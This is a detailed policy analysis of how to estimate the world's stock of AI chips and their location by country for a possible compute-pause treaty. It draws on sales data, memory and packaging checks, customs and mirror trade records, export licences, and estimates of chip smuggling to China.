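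The TPU estimate changed more. In January 2026, experts told the researchers that they had underestimated how quickly Google moves to new TPU generations. The revised estimate has only 5% more chips but 36% more compute, because more of the chips are recent. The current 90% interval for Google's own TPUs at the end of 2025 is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. If the 36% increase applies to that whole stock, the old estimate was around 2.7 million, below the bottom of the current interval.

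Amazon provided the only clean test, and the estimate was too high. On 5 February 2026, a few weeks after You and colleagues estimated 2 to 3 million Trainium2s, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Both steps of the calculation were wrong. Epoch AI's researchers now think that the two campuses held about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, not the 1.3 million first estimated, and that these were nearly three quarters of all Trainium2s, not half.

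A year earlier, the investment bank Morgan Stanley had got much closer. It used orders for chip packaging to forecast that Amazon would receive about 1.1 million Trainium2s in 2025, which fits Amazon's total once the 2024 chips are added. At the time, You and colleagues knew of the forecast but thought it too low. After Amazon's announcement, they reran the data-centre method with explicit uncertainties and got 1.3 to 2.7 million. That range contains the correct total, but the researchers already knew the total when they calculated it.

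Three cases are too few to calculate how often the stated intervals fail, but they do suggest why. The TPU and Trainium estimates each relied on a wrong assumption about how a company operates, and random draws around a wrong assumption cannot correct it. These errors also don't cancel when many quarters are added up, because the same assumption enters every quarter. Negotiators should therefore treat these 90% intervals as too narrow, especially where no company figure exists to check them.

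### What the sales figures leave out

Epoch AI estimates, from fairly limited research, that the chipmakers missing from the database probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most probably have only a small fraction of an H100's speed. In 2025, Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips, each about equal to an H100 by its specifications. It then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, so it probably sold far fewer. The database also omits gaming chips, which can run AI models but are poorly suited to large projects.

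This gap may be growing. In September 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that Broadcom was already delivering a custom chip to OpenAI and expected to begin production shipments of one for Meta. These chips add compute that the database may not cover, and they make it harder to tell how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from TPUs.

The database never subtracts retired or broken chips, but this can inflate the total only slightly. Nvidia's compute revenue between February 2022 and January 2023 was $11.3 billion. At about $12,000 per A100, that is some 940,000 chips, or only 0.3 million H100e. Revenue the following year was $38.9 billion, mostly from H100s at around $30,000 each, which is about 1.3 million H100e. If all these early chips had stopped working by the end of 2026, the total estimated below would be too high by 1.6 million H100e, or about 3%.

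The delay between sale and installation matters more, and it is hard to correct for because the makers' figures don't all refer to the same stage. Nvidia's chips enter the count when the company books the revenue. Amazon said its 1.4 million chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running. The delay could also lengthen if data centres become scarcer. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company could ship many more chips but that he sometimes wondered whether customers could deploy them.

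### Checking the count against memory and packaging

An AI chip needs a processor die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only three companies make in quantity. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, does the packaging that joins the memory to the die for nearly all advanced AI chips. If the sales model overestimates the number of chips, its total will require more memory and packaging than the world produced.

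Epoch AI tests this for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in its components database. It multiplies each chip count by the parts needed per chip and adds an allowance for parts ruined during assembly. It then dates the result eight to ten weeks earlier, because factories use the parts before the chips are sold. According to Epoch AI, the four companies used about 90% of the world's HBM by value and about 87% of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025.

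These percentages set a rough ceiling. If the four companies had made 11% more chips of every kind than the model assumes, they would have used all the world's HBM, and 15% more would have used all the packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that memory makers had effectively sold out. This sets a weaker floor, because if the true number of chips were far lower, someone else must have bought a great deal of memory. The same check doesn't work for processor dies, because AI chips use only about a tenth of the world's advanced production and phones and computers use much of the rest.

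Estimates of supply are also uncertain, with analysts' figures for TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025 ranging from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month. Allowing for such ranges, Epoch AI finds about a 5% chance that its estimated chips would need more memory than existed in 2025, and almost no chance that they would need more packaging capacity than existed. Estimates for single quarters are much less reliable, because an error of a few weeks in the assumed production time puts many chips in the wrong quarter.

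The check is too coarse to settle the Blackwell discrepancy. The 460,000 Blackwells missing from the model would have needed around 230 gigabytes of HBM each. At $15 per gigabyte, their memory would have cost $1.6 billion, less than 5% of the $35 billion the world spent on HBM in 2025. The 10% that the four companies did not use could cover this, so the memory supply is consistent with both 2.54 million and 3 million Blackwells.

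The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is even less useful for estimating Huawei's output. Samsung reportedly shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese companies just before American export controls on it took effect in December 2024. Huawei's 910B chip uses four stacks, so those shipments alone would be enough for about 1.75 million 910Bs, more than twice the highest estimate of Huawei's total output in 2025. The newer 910C and other Chinese chips also need memory, but memory supply clearly can't show whether Huawei made 200,000 chips in 2025 or 800,000.

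Outside analysts offer some support for the American figures. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, against 187,000 in Epoch AI's model. The model's figure for Google in 2025 is 81,000 wafers. One research firm estimated 80,000, while JP Morgan estimated 96,000 for Broadcom, which may include chips for other customers. These analysts probably read the same company reports and trade press, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

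### The world total at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published when the sales database came out in January 2026, put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. Nvidia's accounts then went only to October 2025. Epoch AI's later total of about 20 million covers sales through the end of 2025. Most of the increase must come from the extra months of sales, because the two large revisions nearly cancelled out, with the TPU change adding about 1 million H100e and the Trainium correction removing about 0.7 million.

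The documentation gives the 20 million without an interval, but the known misses allow a rough one. Measured against Huang's figures, the Nvidia count was about 0.85 million H100e too low. If this miss and the two revisions are typical, independent errors of one standard deviation each, they combine as follows:

√(0.85² + 1.0² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.5 million

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, or about 2.5 million here. The total for the end of 2025 would then be 17.5 to 22.5 million H100e, and counting the missing chip makers could raise the upper bound to nearly 25 million. This calculation is based on only three misses and ignores any undiscovered errors.

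Epoch AI, which updated its sales data on 24 November 2026, reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in its third fiscal quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales for the whole of 2026 are 2.5 times the 10 million or more H100e sold in 2025, the total will be at least 45 million by the end of December. Applying the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for the world's compute to the end-of-2025 total of 20 million gives 52 million. Allowing for a proportional error similar to that for 2025, and for chipmakers missing from the data, a reasonable working range is 40 to 60 million H100e sold.

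Nvidia's current quarter ends in late January 2027, and the company will publish its accounts some weeks later. They may be harder to interpret than the last few because Nvidia has begun shipping a new generation of chips, Rubin. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of July. The researchers will again have to estimate a new chip's price and its share of revenue, the two inputs that made Blackwell difficult. If the example clause is triggered by compute installed on 31 December, nobody will be able to make a well-founded estimate until at least the end of the following February.

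## Assigning chips to countries with customs records and export licences

Sales figures show who bought the world's AI chips, but buyers can install them in almost any country. A treaty clause based on location therefore needs evidence of where the chips went. Customs records are the obvious source, because TSMC packages nearly all advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and a chip from Taiwan has to cross at least one border to reach a data centre anywhere else. The records also cover states that would never sign a pause treaty, because most governments publish trade statistics for reasons unrelated to AI.

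### What the customs codes cover

Customs offices sort goods with the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of product codes. The first six digits of a code mean the same thing in nearly every country. Four codes matter most for AI hardware, but all four also cover many other goods.

| Code | Scope | AI goods | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare AI chips | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |
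| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator cards (boards carrying AI chips) | Motherboards, cases, ordinary graphics cards |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers | Ordinary servers and office machines |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some accelerator cards | Other add-on units |

Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia classifies its servers under customs code 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30. It also warns that the codes alone can't be used to tell AI servers from cheap laptops.

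The processor code is the least useful of the four. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, uses it as a proxy for AI chips and puts world imports under it at $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's compute revenue for roughly the same year was $38.9 billion. Even if all of that revenue had come from bare processors that each crossed a border once, it would have equalled only 13% of those imports, and many of Nvidia's chips travel on boards or in servers, which have other codes.

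The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) leaves out the processor code and adds up the other three. The staff caution that the total may be too low, because some AI products fall under other codes, or too high, because these three also cover ordinary computers. It is probably far too high, since countries imported about $134 billion of goods under the three codes between February and April 2025, nearly four times Nvidia's compute revenue for the same months. The difference includes other companies' chips, the rest of the server around each chip, ordinary computers, and goods that crossed more than one border.

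A sudden rise in imports can be misleading. Mainland China and Hong Kong together imported $18.7 billion of these goods in March 2025, up from $8.8 billion in February. Chinese companies were buying Nvidia's H20 in large numbers at the time, but those sales were too small to explain the jump. Nvidia sold only $4.6 billion of H20s in the whole quarter, less than half of the one-month increase.

Shipping documents sometimes name the product, which is much more helpful than a code. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted only the chips that such documents name. This method excludes the laptops, but it also misses every AI chip that the shipper described vaguely. C4ADS had six months of government records and believes its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

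### Converting dollars to H100e

Customs statistics record the value of goods, and often their quantity or weight, but not their computing power. An estimator therefore has to make a conversion:

H100e = declared value × chips' share of that value ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip

The calculation resembles the one for company revenue, except that the estimator often doesn't know which chip a shipment contains. The table below shows how much this matters, using middle price estimates from the sales data. For Google's TPUs, it combines the estimated price of the v7 with the average speed of the TPUs Broadcom shipped in its third fiscal quarter of 2026.

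| Chip | Price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | about $12,000 | 83,000 | 210,000 |
| B200 | $37,200 | 27,000 | 67,000 |
| H100 or H200 | $25,600 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| H20 | $11,400 | 88,000 | 13,000 |

A billion dollars of TPUs has about sixteen times the compute of a billion dollars of H20s, so using one average rate of compute per dollar for all trade would bias national shares. It would overstate China's share, because the H20 was made for the Chinese market, and understate the share of any country where Google installs its TPUs. Judging by China's shares of the world's chips and compute, its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

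Quantities can help by showing the average value of the machines in a shipment. A server with eight H100s costs about $250,000, so a shipment of machines averaging about that much is unlikely to contain laptops. Price changes can still mislead the estimator, especially on the unofficial market. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. If declared values follow such prices, an estimator using the old price would count about three times as many chips as were shipped.

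### Chips that cross several borders

AI servers often pass through several countries before reaching their users. Suppose Taiwan sends $100 million of accelerator cards to Mexico, where a factory builds them into servers and sells them to an American data centre for $140 million. World import statistics then count the same chips twice, for a total of $240 million. Assigning chips by import value would give Mexico 42% of them and the United States 58%, although all of them are in the United States.

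Subtracting exports from imports removes the double counting but creates another problem. Mexico's balance comes to minus $40 million, because the servers it exported include power supplies, cooling equipment and labour that the imported cards did not. The solution is to convert values to chips before subtracting:

chips added in a country = chips imported − chips exported + chips made and kept at home

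If 3,000 chips entered Mexico and 3,000 left, Mexico has gained none. The formula needs good data on exports as well as imports, because if a customs office misses an export, those chips are assigned to the wrong country.

Import totals overstate how many chips stay in a country, especially in transit hubs such as Hong Kong, because they include goods that are only passing through. International databases put Taiwan's trade under "Other Asia", a category for places not listed separately, so an estimator who wants to follow chips from the country that packages most of them has to use Taiwan's own statistics.

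Chip import statistics also miss chips that enter a country inside other products. AEI, an American think tank, estimates that the United States consumed $156 billion of semiconductors of all kinds in 2024, produced $68 billion and imported $40 billion under the codes for chips. The remaining $48 billion must have arrived inside other goods. Most AI chips imported this way should appear under the codes for servers. Counting only chip imports will therefore miss them, but adding chip and server imports together may count the same processor twice.

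### A customs estimate for the whole world

Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI published the AI Chip Imports explorer on 27 October 2026 and updated it on 12 November. It combines customs records with data on domestic production. The production data matter mainly for China, because Huawei chips sold there don't cross a border and so don't appear in customs records. The explorer estimates that 72% of global AI compute is located in the United States and about 10% in China.

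These shares differ greatly from the ones in raw trade statistics. In the first seven months of 2025, countries imported $322 billion of goods under the three codes that the Federal Reserve used. Some of this trade existed before the AI boom. The middle column below roughly removes that earlier trade by subtracting seven average months of 2022 imports from each country's total, then gives each country's share of the remaining growth.

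| Area | Share of import value, January–July 2025 | Share of growth since 2022 | Share of compute, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 52% | 72% |
| China and Hong Kong | 25% | 26% | about 10%, for China |
| European Union | 8% | 6% | |
| Mexico | 6% | 7% | |
| All others | 20% | 9% | |

Removing the older trade raises the American share by twelve points. If all of Mexico's extra imports ended up in the United States, the American share would rise further, to about 59%. Differences in compute per dollar could explain much of the remaining gap, since the United States buys more of the fastest chips and hosts many of Google's. The last column also covers a different period, since it includes everything sold since 2022.

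The subtraction barely changes the figure for China. China imports computer parts for machines that its factories then export, and that trade may have grown too. Goods that pass through Hong Kong on their way to the mainland can also appear twice in the combined figure. Using import value as a substitute for compute would give China and Hong Kong two and a half times the share that Epoch AI gives China.

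Epoch AI summarises the American and Chinese shares as single figures, without uncertainty intervals. Comparing the two countries' records of the same trade gives some idea of how large the errors could be.

### Comparing both sides' records

A legal shipment should appear twice in trade statistics, as an export from one country and an import into another. Economists call these paired records mirror data. They rarely match exactly, even when no one is hiding anything. Goods exported in December may arrive in January, and most countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports.

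Taiwan and the United States are a good test because both keep careful statistics and neither has much reason to hide this trade. The Federal Reserve data give the following totals for 2024.

| Code | Exports recorded by Taiwan | Imports recorded by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 8471.80 | $31.8 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 8473.30 | $6.8 billion | $25.0 billion |
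| Total | $54.5 billion | $47.6 billion |

The server totals match almost exactly, but the totals for the other two codes differ widely. The most likely explanation is that exporters in Taiwan file accelerator cards as "other units" (8471.80) and importers in the United States file the same cards as "parts" (8473.30). A researcher who compared only 8471.80 would find almost 80% of the goods missing from the US records. Across all three codes, Taiwan still recorded $6.9 billion more in exports than the United States recorded in imports. In the first seven months of 2025, the gap between the combined totals was only 3%, although the server totals no longer matched.

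In 2024, Taiwan's total was 15% higher than the American one. An error of that size would change the estimated American share of 72% by only about three percentage points. The true share would be 75% if an estimator had undercounted all the compute entering the United States by that proportion, and 69% if the estimator had overcounted it by as much. The change is small because American compute is most of the world total, so the error raises or lowers the numerator and denominator together.

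### Servers from Malaysia to China

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz used mirror data to look for chips that entered China in breach of American export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

Smuggled goods could appear in China's official statistics because the importer may have little reason to lie. The export would break American rules, but not necessarily Chinese ones. The exporter in Malaysia, however, has a strong reason to hide the destination or the contents. This would produce the gap that Juniewicz found, with accurate records in China and missing ones in Malaysia.

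There are also innocent explanations for the Malaysian gap. Customs offices generally record imports by the country that made the goods, but exports by their destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore who resells it to China, China can record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The two countries may also use different codes for the same goods, as Taiwan and the United States apparently do. The size of the Malaysian gap proves little, because the Taiwanese gap was more than twice as large in dollars. The ratio is more suspicious, since China recorded over six times as much as Malaysia. But the Taiwanese figure for code 8471.80 was nearly five times the American one, and that can be explained without smuggling. The case for smuggling is therefore much stronger if the missing exports don't appear under neighbouring codes or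 as sales to a third country.

Even if every missing server was smuggled, the trade data do not show which chips were inside. At about $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 H100e. If the servers were racks of B200s at $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, the same sum would buy 160,000 to 220,000 H100e. The full range is from half a percent to just over 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. An estimator who trusts the Malaysian records would count this compute in Malaysia, while one who trusts the Chinese records would count it in China, with no change to the world total.

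Mirror data also cannot rule out smuggling, because the records will match if a smuggler hides chips from both customs offices or gives both the same false description. The method is therefore useful for finding suspicious routes but not for estimating total smuggling.

Company-level records can show who imported the goods, though not always where they are now. According to C4ADS, *Bloomberg* and *The New York Times* identified Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Crawford calls Megaspeed a Malaysian company, but the "Pte. Ltd." in its full name is the usual ending for private companies in Singapore. An importer's name is not enough to determine which of the two countries has the chips.

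### What an export licence shows

American export controls, unlike the customs system, have codes specifically for advanced chips. Code 3A090 covers chips above certain performance limits, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. A company generally needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send these products to China, even from a third country.

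A licence application names the exporter, the buyer, any intermediaries and the end user. It also describes the product and gives its quantity, value and intended use. This is far more useful for a treaty than a customs code, because the estimator knows the type of chip and the company that will use it. The main omissions are proof of delivery and, often, the exact building where the chips will run.

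American law treats export licence files as confidential, so outsiders rarely see them, although officials from several departments review them and congressional committees can ask for them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced on 19 November that Mast had made an exception, using powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information from Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China. A treaty secretariat could not rely on such disclosures and would need a standing right to see the files. Other states would also want some way to check them, since the United States would have an interest in the result.

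BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to send to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. If each were as fast as an H100, the approved chips would be 1.5% to 2.2% of the 40 to 60 million H100 equivalents that companies will probably have sold worldwide by the end of 2026.

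EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records cover approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 and mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips China received. A licence only permits a sale. The buyer may order fewer chips than the licence allows, the seller may not have enough, or the importing government may refuse to let them in.

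Licence files also omit chips that are slow enough to export without a licence. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Nvidia designed the card to comply with the export rules. If each card counted as only 0.15 H100e, the same as an H20, the order would still add 450,000 H100e. The treaty would have to specify whether graphics cards like this one count as AI chips.

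### The H200s in Hong Kong

Chips approved for export may not be delivered, as the H200 shows. The US government had barred its export to China, then decided in 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. By early March 2026 Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s, according to IFP, but it reportedly stopped production because the Chinese government had not approved the imports. Later that month Huang announced that production would resume.

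In November, AsiaOne attributed the figure of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. China had let in some chips, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. If "several" means three to five, that is 30,000 to 50,000 chips, plus a small, unknown number that arrived through intermediaries. The mainland would then have received about one H200 for every twelve to twenty waiting in Hong Kong.

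Beijing is holding back approvals because it doesn't want to depend more on American technology. In July *The Information* reported that total Chinese approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. An estimator who counted American licences as deliveries would therefore have overstated these imports many times over. Mainland customs records alone would not have shown the stockpile.

The stored chips could count toward three different places, or none:

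- **Hong Kong**, in customs statistics that treat it as a separate territory.
- **China**, in statistics that combine Hong Kong with the mainland, as the Federal Reserve data do, or on the ownership basis if Chinese companies have already bought the chips.
- **The United States**, on the ownership basis, if Nvidia still owns them.
- **No country**, on the use basis, because nobody is running work on them.

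The example clause excludes them until they are running. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* suggests that they would be difficult to start up in Hong Kong because there is not enough electricity. The treaty should still specify that a party's territory includes any separate customs territories under its control. Otherwise, China could join the treaty and leave a large stock of working chips outside it.

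The 600,000 H200s are equivalent to 1% to 1.5% of the world's expected stock at the end of 2026. China could approve their import at any time, and its companies might have them running a few months later. If China had joined the treaty and the participating states were just below the threshold, the timing of that approval could help determine when the treaty took effect. This is another reason to fix the measurement date in advance.

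### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Customs records and ordinary export licences help little when a Chinese company uses chips in another country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies and other restricted organisations from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Crawford describes new licensing requirements for certain advanced chips and for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China.

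The rule could give estimators a new kind of record. Until now, licence files have mostly covered the movement of chips. An application to serve a Chinese customer from Malaysia would presumably have to name both the data centre and the customer, which would link the chips' location to who uses them. This information would be especially valuable because cloud companies do not publish it.

But the new files will cover only companies that apply. A data centre that drops its Chinese customers does not need a licence, and one that breaks the rule is unlikely to apply for one. Applications could therefore fall sharply while the number of chips in Malaysia stays the same, so they are not a reliable measure of how much compute Chinese companies use abroad.

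## Adjusting for smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

Smuggling and offshore rental both give Chinese companies more computing power than official records show. Smuggled chips run in China, but the records may still place them in Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore, so an estimator has to move them to China's total. Rented chips are in the country listed in the records, so they need a correction only if the treaty assigns compute to the user's country.

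Adjusting for smuggled chips or rented computing doesn't change the world total, because Nvidia's sales figures already include the chips. Suppose smugglers have moved 3% of the world's compute from Malaysia to China without leaving a record. If both countries have joined the treaty, or neither has, the participating states' share stays the same. If only China has joined, their true share is three percentage points higher than the recorded share. If only Malaysia has joined, it is three points lower.

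### Counting from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) provides the most detailed estimate of smuggling, calculated in two ways. The diversion estimate starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains, and the resale estimate starts with the people who sell banned chips inside China.

The diversion estimate uses indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Two cases make up about nine tenths of the compute.

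| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 29,000 | 28,000 |
| Total | nearly 160,000 | about 280,000 |

In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through another company. Prosecutors explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. If those servers had the same mix of chips as the whole, they would amount to only about 29,000 H100e. But prosecutors also say that most of the servers the other company ordered went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of hardware did.

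The size of the order offers a rough check. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the servers that a Bangkok company reportedly received would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has a few hundred megawatts in total. Most of the allegations in the table have not yet been proven in court. Supermicro responded to earlier reports of smuggling by saying that it follows all American export controls, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025).

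### Why the detection rate matters most

The known cases are only part of the total. To estimate the rest, the researchers need a detection rate, the fraction of smuggled compute that journalists or prosecutors have found:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × fraction that reached China ÷ detection rate

A simplified version of the calculation uses the middle of each assumed range. Three quarters of the Supermicro compute is 106,000 H100e, and half of the Megaspeed compute is about 55,000. Adding the smaller cases brings the total to 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves 152,000 H100e. The last step is to divide that figure by the detection rate.

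| Detection rate | Calculation | Smuggled compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 152,000 ÷ 0.10 | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 152,000 ÷ 0.25 | 610,000 H100e |
| 80% | 152,000 ÷ 0.80 | 190,000 H100e |

These three detection rates are the bottom, middle and top of the range the researchers consider plausible. They estimate that 530,000 H100e were diverted, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone changes the estimate by a factor of eight, which covers nearly all of that interval. The other inputs matter less. With detection fixed at 25%, setting them all to their lowest values gives about 240,000 H100e and setting them all to their highest gives 1.05 million, a factor of about four.

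The evidence for the detection rate is thin. The researchers drew on detection rates for other crimes, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. They argue that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than many illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the rate is 15% or 50%. The study also gives two upper limits for the rate, 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote. Using 60% would raise the lowest figure in the table from 190,000 to about 250,000.

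Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared smuggling to an iceberg in an interview with Tavenner and said it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% lies below the surface. With the figures above, 50% would mean 300,000 H100e and 90% would mean 1.5 million.

The detection rate also changes whenever a large case becomes public. Prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges in March 2026, although BIS, the American export-control agency, had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before. Without that case, the same calculation at 25% detection gives about 270,000 H100e, less than half the figure that includes it. The charges did not change how many chips had entered China by the end of 2025, so an estimator who keeps the detection rate constant will report a false jump in smuggling each time prosecutors announce a large case.

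### Counting from sellers in China

Selling chips in breach of American export controls isn't illegal in China, so many sellers advertise openly. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 stores. One seller told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric midpoints, which suit such lopsided ranges, are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips. The researchers think about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers.

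75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

A few very large sellers would raise that figure. For 2025 the researchers widen the range to between 20 and 200 sellers, because fewer reports counted them. They also allow for much larger volumes between April and July, when the United States blocked sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of banned chips entered China in those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million.

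The simulation also assumes that shocks to the whole market affect every seller's volume, while each seller's volume also varies separately. Treating the volumes as fully independent would make the total look too certain, because busy sellers would offset quiet ones, while using a single random draw for every seller would make it look too uncertain. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

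### Blending the two estimates

Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. Each round of the simulation draws one value from each estimate and averages them. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The blended interval is much narrower than either of its parts. Its top is 5.5 times its bottom, compared with 9 times for diversion and 10 times for resale. Averaging narrows a range because errors in the two estimates often offset each other, but it has its full effect only when the errors are independent. The published blend appears to rest on that assumption, because averaging independent draws from smooth, skewed curves fitted to the two published ranges comes within a few per cent of the published interval.

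The two estimates overlap. Five of the smaller cases appear in both, and the *Financial Times* investigation repeatedly mentions Supermicro servers. The researchers say they can't tell how many of those servers were the ones in the indictment. A more cautious approach would treat the two methods as alternatives and draw from one or the other at random. With the same fitted curves, that gives roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million H100e, or between 1% and nearly 10% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, compared with 1.5% to 8% in the published interval.

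### How independent the published estimates are

Two earlier estimates reached similar totals. Grunewald and Fist's estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers only 2024. ChinaTalk used it as the starting point for an estimate of smuggling in 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
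| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk together | Both years | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's median estimate is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in compute, so much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes that more of them were older H100s.

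Smuggling estimates such as CNAS's depend heavily on what reporters happen to find. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. By June 2025, their median estimate for that year was about 140,000, eleven times as many, because six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned hardware. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist consider this figure unreliable because some listings are probably fake and the largest sales probably never appear online. However, it is close to their median estimate, which rests on a different kind of evidence.

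The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model takes its 2024 seller count and most of its range for chips per seller from CNAS. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. The people overlap too, since Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria all commented on Epoch AI's study before publication. Only the diversion estimate adds much separate evidence, and most of that comes from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. The three medians, which fall between 100,000 and 500,000 chips, should therefore count as perhaps one and a half independent estimates.

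### Counting one company's chips

Even one firm's chips can be hard to count. Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for. According to Grunewald, Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

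Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't said how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) reports that the US government still suspects some went to China, and that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.

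Epoch AI's study, published before Nvidia's statement, allows for anything from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips having reached China. In the simplified calculation at 25% detection, the total is about 430,000 H100e if none did and 780,000 if all did. The difference of 350,000 is more than three times the compute of the missing chips, because the model adds undetected shipments for each detected one.

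If Nvidia is right that the missing chips were in storage, the example clause would exclude them, just as it excludes the H200s in Hong Kong. It would count the 86,000 chips found in the first audit toward the country where they run, even though Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

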